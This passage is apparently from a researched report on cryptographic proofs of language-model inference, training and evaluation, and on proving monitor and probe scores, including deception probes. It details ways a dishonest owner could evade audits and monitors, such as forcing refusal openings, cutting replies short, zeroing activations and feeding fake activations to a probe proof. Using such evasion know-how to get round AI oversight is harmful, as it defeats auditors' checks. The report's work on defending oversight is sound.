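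Sun and colleagues included zero knowledge in their system. They used Pedersen commitments, which hide the data behind a random term and rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. They also used masked versions of sum-check, whose overhead becomes negligible as the computation grows. The randomness in a hiding commitment can run out. According to *Sable*, the weight commitment in FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in 2026, can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the owner needs a new commitment.

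### What the finished proof states

The basic statement to be proved is that the weights behind a given commitment, run as a specified integer model on a given input, produced a given output. *Sable* defines this in more detail. Its statement contains the commitment to the weights, the complete prompt, the generated tokens, the rules for generating them, and a random number from the client. A separate digest fixes every scale and lookup table. The client has to get both the digest and the commitment from a trusted source, such as a public registry, because an owner who could supply its own tables could change the model without changing the weights.

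The other items close loopholes. The client's random number determines the random choices made in picking tokens, so the owner can't generate many answers and prove only the one it likes. The rules specify when an answer may end. Otherwise, any beginning of a valid answer would also be valid, and the owner could cut a reply off just before a damaging sentence. The prompt must include everything the model received. If the owner secretly added an instruction such as "refuse anything suspicious", the proof would be for a different input, and a verifier who knows the intended prompt would reject it.

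*FlashProve-Next* proves a looser statement about the floating-point model that the service runs. It records the computation and checks random samples of it against a tolerance for rounding errors. An accepted proof shows that the share of incorrect computation is below a public threshold. With the default threshold of one half, an owner could skip nearly half of the work on every answer without being caught. A lower threshold needs more samples and a longer proof. Auditors therefore must choose between an exact statement about an integer model, which might not be the model the owner serves, and an approximate statement about the model the owner does serve.

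Neither system proves where or when the computation took place. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the owner proves it has a valid record of the computation, which it could have produced on any machine and after the answer was sent.

For the audit of 100 dangerous requests, the owner would supply 100 replies, each with a proof that refers to the same commitment. The auditor could then count the refusals itself. To keep the replies secret too, the owner can move them into the witness, write the counting rule as further equations and lookups, and prove only that the committed weights gave at least 95 refusals.

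## How large a model can be proved today, and at what cost?

By late 2026, an owner could prove individual replies from a language model with 400 billion parameters, at several dozen times the cost of computing them. *Sable* traces the field from zkCNN, which in 2021 applied sum-check to convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks, to zkLLM, which in 2024 proved language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. zkGPT took about 22 seconds on a CPU for GPT-2, a far smaller model. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) rate both language-model systems lower, describing zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as concentrating on components such as softmax. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best zero-knowledge checks at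 thousands of times slower than running the model, which made them infeasible for large models.

### The main systems of late 2026

Part of the recent gain in speed comes from proving a reply after the model has finished it. A model generates one token at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass, predicting the next token at every position. The prover can therefore run the prompt and reply through the model once and show that each token of the reply matches the model's prediction. Proving each token as the model generates it would require repeating earlier work at every step or keeping track of a growing memory.

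Gailly and colleagues take this approach for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. They prove about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which they say is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. When several machines share the work, they prove up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

The table gives the main published result of each system. The developers used different GPUs, so only large differences in speed mean much.

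| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Integer model; by default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Integer model; every token of a reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core | No |
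| *DeepProve* | Gemma 3 | Every token of a reply | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Yes |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | Floating-point model; 153 random samples of the computation | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | – | Intended, but the secrecy argument for this prover is unfinished |

A company called Attestable claims comparable speeds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the company's figure of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. But as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that would let others repeat the measurement. It also had not said which proof system it uses, so nobody outside the company could check whether that system is sound.

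### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts with the problem that users can't tell whether a reply came from the model the developer names, or whether a routing service substituted a cheaper model or an attacker altered the text on its way. FlashProve's proofs are meant to settle that question, and Anthropic suggests they could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

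The developers tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, using a version that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts: its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and a small router picks which of them process each token. Each token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and the prover has to account only for the arithmetic of those parameters. The work per token is therefore closer to that of a conventional 17-billion-parameter model than to that of a 400-billion-parameter one. *Sable* calculates that FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token on Maverick as *Sable* does on a conventional 32-billion-parameter model.

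The commitment and the memory requirement still depend on all 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. This is consistent with the hiding commitment's limit of 688,127 batches of 24 requests each. The prover runs on one 80 GB GPU because it loads the weights one layer at a time, but the machine also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

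On one H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second, counting all tokens read, most of which may belong to the prompt. At that speed, a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 9 seconds on average, but the prover works on 24 texts together, so the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request, and that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. This is expected when a single pass produces the predictions for all positions.

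An earlier proof system, VerInf, was far slower on the same model, Maverick. It needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report.

Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, takes to process the same text as a prompt. At the heaviest load tested, the overhead was about 94 times. Generating a token generally uses more GPU time than reading one, so the overhead relative to an entire exchange should be somewhat lower.

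The audit of 100 dangerous requests takes modest resources. If each request and its reply fit into 1,024 tokens, the owner can prove them in five batches, which take less than 20 minutes on one H100 once the commitment is ready. The auditor downloads about 1.9 GB of proofs and checks them in about half an hour on a 24-thread processor. But to prove every reply of a commercial service, the owner would need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for each GPU that now reads prompts.

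The prototype has other limits. It works only for mixtures of experts, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. It also assumes the model always picks its highest-ranked token, whereas commercial services usually pick at random among the likely ones. *Sable* adds that a FlashProve proof doesn't cover the stopping rule, so a reply the owner has cut short still verifies. The restriction to one kind of architecture may be the easiest to lift. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build separate zero-knowledge protocols for the individual operations in a language model and combine them to suit whatever architecture the owner has.

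### What the formal proofs of FlashProve cover

FlashProve includes proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. This is unusual care for a research prototype, but the proofs cover only part of the system. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs all agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

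Two programs can check the proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow, but the developers have proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is faster and produced the 17-second figure. It has no such guarantee, although the two programs agreed on every test proof. An auditor who wants the guarantee can run the Lean program, at least on the most important proofs.

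The owner has no equivalent option, because the developers haven't formally verified the prover's code, on which zero knowledge depends. If a programming error made the prover reuse random numbers, for example, its proofs could pass both verifiers and still reveal information about the weights. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that how long a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights, a risk that this version doesn't address. The definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator to reproduce the content of the messages but not their timing. An owner could send proofs on a fixed schedule to hide most of this variation.

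### Sable

*Sable* proves more about each reply than FlashProve, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops, but it hides less. On one workstation GPU, it takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds to prove 16,384, which is 16 times FlashProve's maximum. For 4,096 tokens, it takes 121.8 seconds with Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

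These times are 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve's ratios are 72 to 94, but the two sets of ratios can't be used to compare the provers' efficiency because their baselines differ. *Sable*'s baseline is its own engine running the integer model, while FlashProve's is a highly optimised program running the floating-point model. At public GPU prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The audit's 100 proofs would cost $6.40 and take about two and a half hours, and the auditor would have to download about 13 GiB.

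*Sable* suits open models because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. For these models it has an advantage over FlashProve, since anyone can recompute *Sable*'s commitment from the published weights, and the commitment can be reused indefinitely. *Sable* proposes to add secrecy and shrink the proofs with recursion, in which a second, smaller proof shows that the verifier would have accepted the first. So far it includes only the first component of that second proof.

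### The proved model and the served model

Several measurements show how far the integer models that FlashProve and *Sable* prove diverge from the floating-point models that most services run.

On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, *Sable* found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token highest as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of this gap comes from storing queries and keys, the numbers that attention multiplies to get its scores, in 8 bits. Choosing better scales for these numbers removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B, without making the proofs take more computation. According to figures *Sable* cites, FlashProve disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and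 9.4% in another.

Small rates of disagreement add up over a reply. If two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, the probability that they agree on 100 tokens in a row is 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. This is only a rough guide, because real disagreements aren't independent and a model's own writing is more predictable than an encyclopedia. But in a direct test that Ticong reports, none of the 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

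The two versions can still be about equally capable. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), *Sable*'s integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. So an auditor can expect the integer model to behave like the served one on average, but can't conclude from a proof that the served model would have given any particular reply. Differences in individual replies could decide the result when a criterion has a sharp threshold. For example, an integer model that refuses 96 of the 100 requests passes, even if the floating-point model would have refused only 94.

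FlashProve has an option to accept some tokens other than the highest-ranked one, which lets more floating-point replies pass. This weakens the proof, because a dishonest owner can use the same option to steer a reply towards tokens that the model ranked slightly lower.

### Checking samples of the floating-point computation

*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by independent researcher Liang Song, proposes a way to prove the computation that the service actually performs. The owner first publishes a hiding commitment to the deployed weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts, and a rule for how much rounding error each kind of operation may introduce. The service then runs as usual while extra software records the numbers passed between blocks of the computation. When a reply is complete, the prover commits to this record, and a hash selects blocks and generated tokens at random, favoring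 blocks that require more computation.

For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the permitted error. If the permitted error were 0.001 for the layer whose exact output was 0.255, a recorded output of 0.2554 would pass, while 0.2575, the result with 8-bit numbers, would fail. Rounding errors can't accumulate from layer to layer because every check starts from the service's own recorded inputs, so the permitted error can be small enough to expose an owner who secretly uses cheaper, coarser weights.

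At the default threshold of 50%, a proof takes 315 samples. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises this to 2,073 samples and requires about 6.6 times as much proving. *FlashProve-Next* defends the default by arguing that realistic ways of saving money affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. In one measurement, coarser weights put 68% of the computation, by cost, outside the tolerance, and a stricter accounting rule raised this to 100%.

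That defence is better suited to a customer who fears being overcharged than to an auditor who fears dangerous behaviour. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes small changes to the output by an owner who has done all the computation, but a few tokens can determine what a reply says. If an owner forced the opening words "I can't help with that" and let the model continue, the model would probably write the rest of a refusal, which the auditor would count as the model's own. The later tokens would all be genuine predictions from the altered opening, so the share of false tokens would stay far below one half, and below 10% in a reply of reasonable length.

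Two other gaps concern the computation itself:

- An owner could set the model's internal record of the prompt to zero above an early layer. The later layers would then be consistent with one another. *FlashProve-Next* estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the replies.
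- An owner could skip earlier tokens to which attention gives very little weight. The effect is smaller than ordinary rounding, so no tolerance that accepts honest work can exclude it. On Qwen3-4B, with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, an ideal choice of what to skip would save 34% to 55% of the computation if the proof checked only attention's outputs.

The experiments are also much smaller than the design. The run on Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time and used a random seed from outside. Its bound on the chance of deception was weaker, at about one in a million. The prover in that run has not been shown to be zero-knowledge, because constructing the required simulator is still an open problem. A demonstration on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B took only 1.49 seconds, but it proved a narrower statement and made the weights it checked public.

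### When no proof arrives

If a service runs the floating-point model and its reply differs from the integer model's, even an honest owner cannot attach a valid proof. *FlashProve-Next* argues that the missing proof itself leaks information. The replies differ when rounding changes the choice between closely ranked tokens, which depends on activations that should stay secret. A customer who sends many requests and notes which replies lack a proof therefore learns something about those activations.

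The simulator has to imitate everything the verifier sees, including the gaps, without access to the weights. Suppose the owner fails to prove one reply in 1,000. If the simulator never leaves a gap, someone who watches 1,000 replies from the real service has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one gap and so telling the two apart. If the simulator leaves gaps at random, they fall on the wrong requests. *FlashProve-Next* concludes that any failure rate above zero eventually gives the observer a substantial advantage.

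This flaw comes from combining floating-point replies with exact integer proofs. An owner who serves the integer model's replies can prove them except on the rare inputs where that model is undefined. For owners who serve floating-point replies, *FlashProve-Next* sets its tolerances so that honest computation passes whenever the software follows the published rounding rules. Its target is at most one failure in about a million replies, even on prompts designed to cause failures.

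Tests on five models produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm the target. The true rate could still be about 1.6 false rejections per million blocks, and at that rate a proof that samples about 300 blocks would fail about once in 2,000 replies. The claim therefore depends on the mathematical argument about rounding and on whether the GPU software follows the rules.

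### Cheaper checks for a verifier who has the model

Much of this computation goes into hiding the weights from the verifier. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs far less computation when the verifier already has the weights. As the model writes, the service records short fingerprints of its activations. The verifier later runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. The fingerprints come from a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar outputs for similar data, so the check works even when different GPUs or orders of addition change the rounding. An ordinary hash would change completely with the slightest rounding difference.

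In their tests, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. The verifier needs only a fraction of the original computing time, because a model can process a finished text faster than it can generate one. But this result is statistical and covers only the substitutions they tried, whereas the soundness of a cryptographic proof covers every strategy open to a prover with realistic computing power. *FlashProve-Next* points out that such checks also require the full prompt and, where the verifier repeats the generation, the random seed. They suit open models or a regulator with lawful access to the weights, but are no use to an outside auditor whom the owner won't trust with a copy.

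*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prover commit to a record of the whole computation and open only a few randomly chosen parts. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this cut the prover's time from minutes to milliseconds, in exchange for weaker soundness.

### Proofs of training

A proof of inference takes the committed weights as given. To prove where they came from, the owner has to prove the training run, a long series of small updates. For each update, the proof must show that the model's predictions on a batch of training data were computed correctly, that the corrections to the weights follow from the errors in those predictions, and that the new weights equal the old ones plus the corrections. The new weights need their own commitment before the next update. Sun and colleagues' zkDL proves updates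 of this kind.

Proving the training of a large language model is out of reach at current speeds. Suppose a developer trains a model like Maverick on 10 trillion tokens, and a prover could handle them at FlashProve's 110 tokens a second. Proving the predictions alone would take one H100 about 2,900 years, or 10,000 of them about 15 weeks. Calculating the corrections typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as the predictions, so the complete proof might take all 10,000 most of a year. The mismatch between integer and floating-point models is also a bigger problem in training, because each update starts from the result of the last one and small differences can grow over many thousands of updates.

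An owner can avoid replaying the training run by proving something about the finished model instead. zkLLMPoT (October 2026), for example, proves the result of an auditor's evaluation. The computation needed for the proof depends on the length of the test, not the length of the training run. But a good score doesn't show how the owner obtained the weights. An owner that copied them from a competitor, or trained them on data it had promised not to use, could prove the same score.

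## Can a proof attest to properties of a model's internal state?

A proof can cover anything a program can calculate from the weights, including the model's activations. How much it tells an auditor depends on the kind of claim. "The model refused 96 of these 100 requests" covers a fixed test set, while "No small change to this input alters the answer" covers every input in a region, usually infinitely many. "The probe found no sign of deception while the model wrote this reply" covers the activations during one run. Owners can now prove test results for large language models, but they can prove claims about regions only for far smaller networks. Existing work on activations proves a score calculated from them, but not the model's computation that led to it.

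### Results on a fixed test set

Two projects in 2024 worked out how to prove test results, using models that are tiny by current standards. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the model's owner publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model normally on every test input, and then generates a proof for each answer. All the proofs contain the same hash, so the owner can't use one model for the easy questions and another for the hard ones. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers.

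The experiments covered eight models. A linear regression with about 30 parameters took 0.1 seconds per proof. The decoder of an image generator, with about 1.07 million parameters, took 142 seconds. A small language model called nanoGPT took 2,781 seconds for a single token. It has only 250,000 parameters, but it performs about four times as many operations as the decoder, and the work of proving depends on the number of operations. Proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken more than three days.

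Publishing all these proofs also publishes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that checks the individual ones and outputs only the final score. The auditor then can't check the answers for anything else. For example, a facial recognition system's overall accuracy can hide that it works much better on white and male faces.

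Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended the audit to the training data. In their system, ZkAudit, the owner commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then propose any function of the data and the weights, and the owner publishes its result with a proof. They tested this on MobileNet v2 image classifiers and a small film recommender, and estimated the price of three audits from cloud computing rates:

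- To find out whether the recommender suppresses an item, the audit estimates the item's rank by comparing it with randomly chosen others. This cost $0.42 with 600 samples and $10.59 with 14,979.
- To look for copyrighted pictures, the audit compares features of each of 1,020 training images with features of the copyright holder's work. This cost $108.
- To measure how the recommendations would change under different inputs or training settings, the owner trains the recommender twice and proves both runs. This cost $8,456.

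The sample sizes in the ranking audit come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an estimate from N random samples is too high by more than ε at e^(−2Nε²). For 600 samples and an error of 5 percentage points, this bound is e⁻³, or about 5%. Sampling lets the owner prove a claim about a large collection without running the model on all of it, but with a small chance of error.

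*zkLLMPoT* applies the same kind of statement to language models. The architecture, test sequences and claimed score are public, while the weights and activations are in the witness. The witness can also include a second version of the model, so an owner could prove how an update changed the score without revealing either version.

### Claims about every input in a region

A test set can't show that a model's answer stays the same under every small change to an input, because there are too many such changes to try. But the model's owner can sometimes calculate limits that hold for all of them at once.

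If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, its value is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is highest when x₁ is largest and x₂ is smallest, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. These two calculations show that the value always lies between 1.2 and 1.8.

These limits become too loose when a network has several layers. Suppose a second neuron computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. From the limits alone, the result could be anywhere from 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 to 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. But the result is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The range from the limits is too wide because they don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

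CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps this information by bounding each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. The formulas can cancel, as they do here, and CROWN inserts the worst-case inputs only at the end. Activation functions aren't linear, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input z is between −1 and 2, its output is never below the line z and never above the line ⅔(z + 1), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. To bound a layer, CROWN works backwards from that layer to the input, replacing each activation function with one of its lines.

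PANDA, a system by Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, proves such bounds without needing to show the weights. The input, the size of the region around it, the architecture and the final claim are public. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the claim might be that the score for "8" never exceeds the score for "3" anywhere in the region. The owner then takes three steps:

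1. The owner runs CROWN in whole-number arithmetic outside the proof and records every intermediate bound.
2. The owner commits to the weights and this record.
3. The owner proves that each step in the record follows from the earlier ones.

Most steps are matrix products, which sum-check handles, but some depend on the signs of secret numbers. In the neuron above, the upper limit combines the positive weight 2 with the highest x₁ and the negative weight −1 with the lowest x₂. The owner splits the weights into a positive part (2, 0) and a negative part (0, −1), proves the split with lookups, and multiplies each part by the appropriate ends of the ranges.

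CROWN searches for lines that fit each activation function closely. The proof can skip this search because it only has to show that the lines the owner found are valid. For ReLU, it checks that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the range and that the lower line is either 0 or z. S-shaped functions such as tanh are harder, because a line could be above the curve at every point the verifier checks and fall below it in between. Zhong and colleagues check only the points where the gap between line and curve can be smallest, which are the ends of the range and any points where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with any given slope, so four checks are enough.

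Two of those four points can lie outside the range, where the line doesn't have to be above the curve. Revealing whether they do would leak information about the secret bounds. PANDA therefore uses slightly stricter conditions that have the same form in every case and that CROWN's lines always satisfy.

On one processor core, PANDA took 226 seconds to prove a claim about a digit-reading ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, and the verifier took 9.6 seconds to check the proof. With tanh instead of ReLU, proving took 334 seconds. Zhong and colleagues describe these networks as about 10,000 times larger than those in earlier proofs of this kind. In their tests, PANDA proved every claim that CROWN could establish.

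The version they measured is not zero-knowledge. They estimate that adding secrecy would multiply proving time by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the present software with confidential weights. An accepted proof establishes that the rounded equations of the CROWN record hold, but the paper does not show that these equations imply robustness, even for the rounded network. Another 2026 system, Azkaban, handles rounding rigorously, but according to Zhong and colleagues, its proving is slower and its proofs are much larger.

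Such proofs are a long way off for language models. PANDA's work grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so a network with 64 layers of 5,000 neurons would take about 30,000 times as much work as the digit network. A language model also has that many neurons for each token, so a text of 100 tokens could multiply the work by up to another million. PANDA covers only plain feed-forward networks. Attention multiplies activations by one another, which would need new kinds of bounds. The slack between the two lines also tends to build up over many layers, until the final bounds are too wide to prove anything.

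The region is also hard to define for text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital's risk model, whose output should not change when a patient's report contains a typo or a synonym. PANDA can cover a small box around the list of numbers that represents the report, but the box may not contain the rewordings people actually use, and some points in it may not correspond to sensible text.

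### A property built into the weights

Some claims about all inputs are much easier to prove because they depend on a simple relation between weights. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proves one such claim for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing language model behaves. It assumes an open model and a public monitor that reads certain combinations of the model's activations. The adapter's publisher proves that the adapter reads only what the monitor also reads.

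Suppose the model has three activations and the monitor reads only the first two. An adapter that reads all three with weights (4, 1, 0) passes because its output is a linear combination of the two activations the monitor reads. An adapter with weights (4, 1, 2) fails because it also uses the third activation. In general, if the rows of a matrix M describe what the monitor reads and the rows of a matrix A describe what the adapter reads, the publisher must prove that A = CM for some secret matrix C. This equation covers every input, and proving it doesn't require running the model.

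Proving took 6.4 to 48 seconds per certificate, and the proofs were about 6 KB. The publisher has to design the adapter to satisfy the equation from the start, because ordinary training produces adapters that don't. The certificate also doesn't show whether the adapter does harm in ways the monitor can see. Dahlem and Vieira call the assumption that the monitor watches for the right thing "a declared premise, not a proved one".

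### Reading the activations in a single run

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether some feature is present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. To test whether the model's first hidden layer carries information about the input's language, researchers train a probe to guess "English" or "French" from that layer's activations. They compare each guess with the true answer, adjust the probe's weights, and repeat until the error levels off. If the final error is low, some properties of the activations correlate with the input's language.

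Many probes are just a weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose three activations are (2, −1, 3), the probe's weights are (1, 4, 2), and the probe flags a reply when the score is at least 3. The score is

1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 4,

so the probe flags this reply. A proof of the model's run already shows that the committed weights and the given input produced these activations. To add the probe, the owner needs an equation for the score s, which is the sum above, and a few more for the verdict. Let b be 1 if the probe flags the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The owner proves that

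b × (b − 1) = 0, and

d = b × (s − 3) + (1 − b) × (2 − s),

and uses a lookup to show that d is not negative. Here b = 1 and d = 1. If the owner claimed that b = 0, then d would be 2 − 4 = −2. Modulo 97 that is 95, which is not in a table of the numbers from 0 to 47, so the lookup would fail. For any score within the table's range, only the correct verdict has a valid proof, and the owner can prove it whether the reply passes or fails.

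The probe adds almost no work to the proof, and nearly all the proving time goes to the model's run. For a model with 5,000 activations per token at the chosen layer, the probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 32 billion. With 8-bit activations and weights, the score stays below 81 million, so it can't wrap around *Sable*'s prime of about 2.1 billion.

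The statement must also fix which layer and which tokens the probe reads, and how it combines them. Otherwise, the owner could choose whichever reading gives the more convenient verdict. These choices can change the quality of the result considerably, as the experiments of Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, show. Their monitor estimates whether a model's answer follows from the documents it was given. It averages the activations for the most distinctive words of the answer into a vector a, and compares this with a vector e that represents the documents, using the squared distance

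D² = (a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which supported answers rarely vary. If D exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the answer.

The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On medical questions with Llama-3-8B, the monitor reached 0.942 when it averaged eight tokens, but 0.884 when it used only the last token. On the same task, a conventional linear probe reached 0.882 and GPT-4o, judging from the text, reached 0.948.

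Yu and colleagues also built a zero-knowledge proof of the score, which they say takes about 12 milliseconds. That is surprisingly fast, because Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per token and Σ⁻¹ therefore has nearly 17 million entries. An independent test would be useful. The proof can be this fast only because it leaves out the language model. It takes the activations as secret inputs and doesn't show that any model produced them.

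This omission is serious for an auditor who distrusts the owner. In the earlier example, an owner who could choose the activations could replace (2, −1, 3) with (0, 0, 0) and prove a score of 0. The proof would be sound, because it shows only that some activations have this score. In *LatentAudit*, Σ⁻¹ is also part of the witness, so the owner could choose a matrix that makes every distance small unless a commitment fixed it in advance. The proof is more useful where both parties already trust the source of the activations, such as isolated hardware.

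*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proves the output of LIME, a common method for explaining a single decision. The proof includes the model's computation, but the explanation doesn't use activations. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of it, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The largest coefficients indicate which details of the application mattered most.

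A bank that chose the altered applications itself could make a discriminatory decision look harmless. In *ExpProof*, the bank therefore commits to a random number, the customer sends another, and a hash of their sum determines the samples. The proof checks a mathematical condition that shows the linear formula is the best one instead of repeating the search for it, much as PANDA checks its lines without searching for them. Yadav and colleagues tested the system on ReLU networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). For the networks, with the standard version of LIME, proving took at most 1.5 minutes and verification 0.12 seconds.

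A literature search found no published proof that combines a probe with the full computation of a large language model, though one may exist. The components are available, since FlashProve and *zkLLMPoT* already treat the activations as part of the witness, and the equations that a probe adds are simple. *FlashProve-Next* checks only random samples of the computation, so it would probably miss the change if the owner altered just the activations that the probe reads. A proof using that design would have to check that part of the computation every time, along with everything it depends on.

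Rounding can also push a score across the threshold if it was already close. Yu and colleagues found that their monitor kept 99.8% of its original AUROC with 16 bits after the binary point, but only 82.4% with 8 bits. At 16 bits the score moved by at most 0.04, so they made the threshold stricter by that amount. This margin covers errors from rounding the finished activations, but would not cover the larger differences that arise when an entire language model runs in integer arithmetic.

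### From a correct score to a property of the model

Suppose a model's owner proves that a deception probe scored below its threshold on all 100 of an auditor's requests. To conclude that the model isn't deceptive, the auditor needs four further premises: the committed weights are the ones in use, the requests are representative, the probe tracks deception, and it continues to do so under new conditions. Cryptography can help establish the first, but testing the other three requires experiments.

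The owner could commit to a well-behaved model and serve a different one. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the owner to prove, for some of the replies they receive, that the committed weights produced them. If the owner serves another model for 5% of requests and customers challenge 60 replies at random, the probability that they miss every substitution is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Each proof covers only the reply being challenged, and a failed challenge is hard to interpret if the service runs a floating-point model whose replies sometimes differ from the integer model's. A certificate about the weights alone doesn't show which model is being served. Dahlem and Vieira add a check that prevents an adapter from loading if it doesn't match its commitment, but the server's operator has to run that check honestly.

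South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, if an auditor draws 100 requests at random from a larger collection and the model passes on 95 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it would pass on at least about 83% of the collection. This bound covers only that collection, and a user who is trying to make the model misbehave doesn't choose requests from it at random.

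A successful probe shows that something in the model's activations correlates with the feature of interest in the probe's training examples. If most of the dangerous requests in those examples were about chemistry, the probe may have learned to recognise chemistry. It would then flag a harmless chemistry homework question and miss a dangerous question about another subject. A proof of the probe's score would be valid despite either error. Researchers can look for such errors by testing the probe on examples that separate the two features, such as harmless chemistry questions and dangerous questions about other subjects.

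Yu and colleagues tested their monitor outside the setting where they calibrated it, using medical questions and questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles.

| Calibrated on | Tested on medical questions | Tested on Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.942 | 0.916 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.902 | 0.928 |

Using the wrong calibration lowered the AUROC by 0.040 on the medical questions and 0.012 on the Wikipedia questions. These losses are small, but both sets contain factual questions with supplied documents, and the researchers created the bad answers in the same way for both. The type of error made a larger difference. On the Wikipedia questions with Llama-2, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.988 at separating supported answers from contradicted ones, but only 0.821 when the documents partly supported the answer.

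AUROC also measures only how well a monitor ranks answers, regardless of the threshold. The figures in the table therefore can't show whether a threshold chosen for medical questions suits other questions. The verdict in a proof depends on that threshold, so an auditor would need to know how many bad answers pass and how many good ones fail at the exact value written into the statement. Results for factual errors are also weak evidence about deception, where the model's behaviour might itself change under the new conditions.

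### Limits on any check

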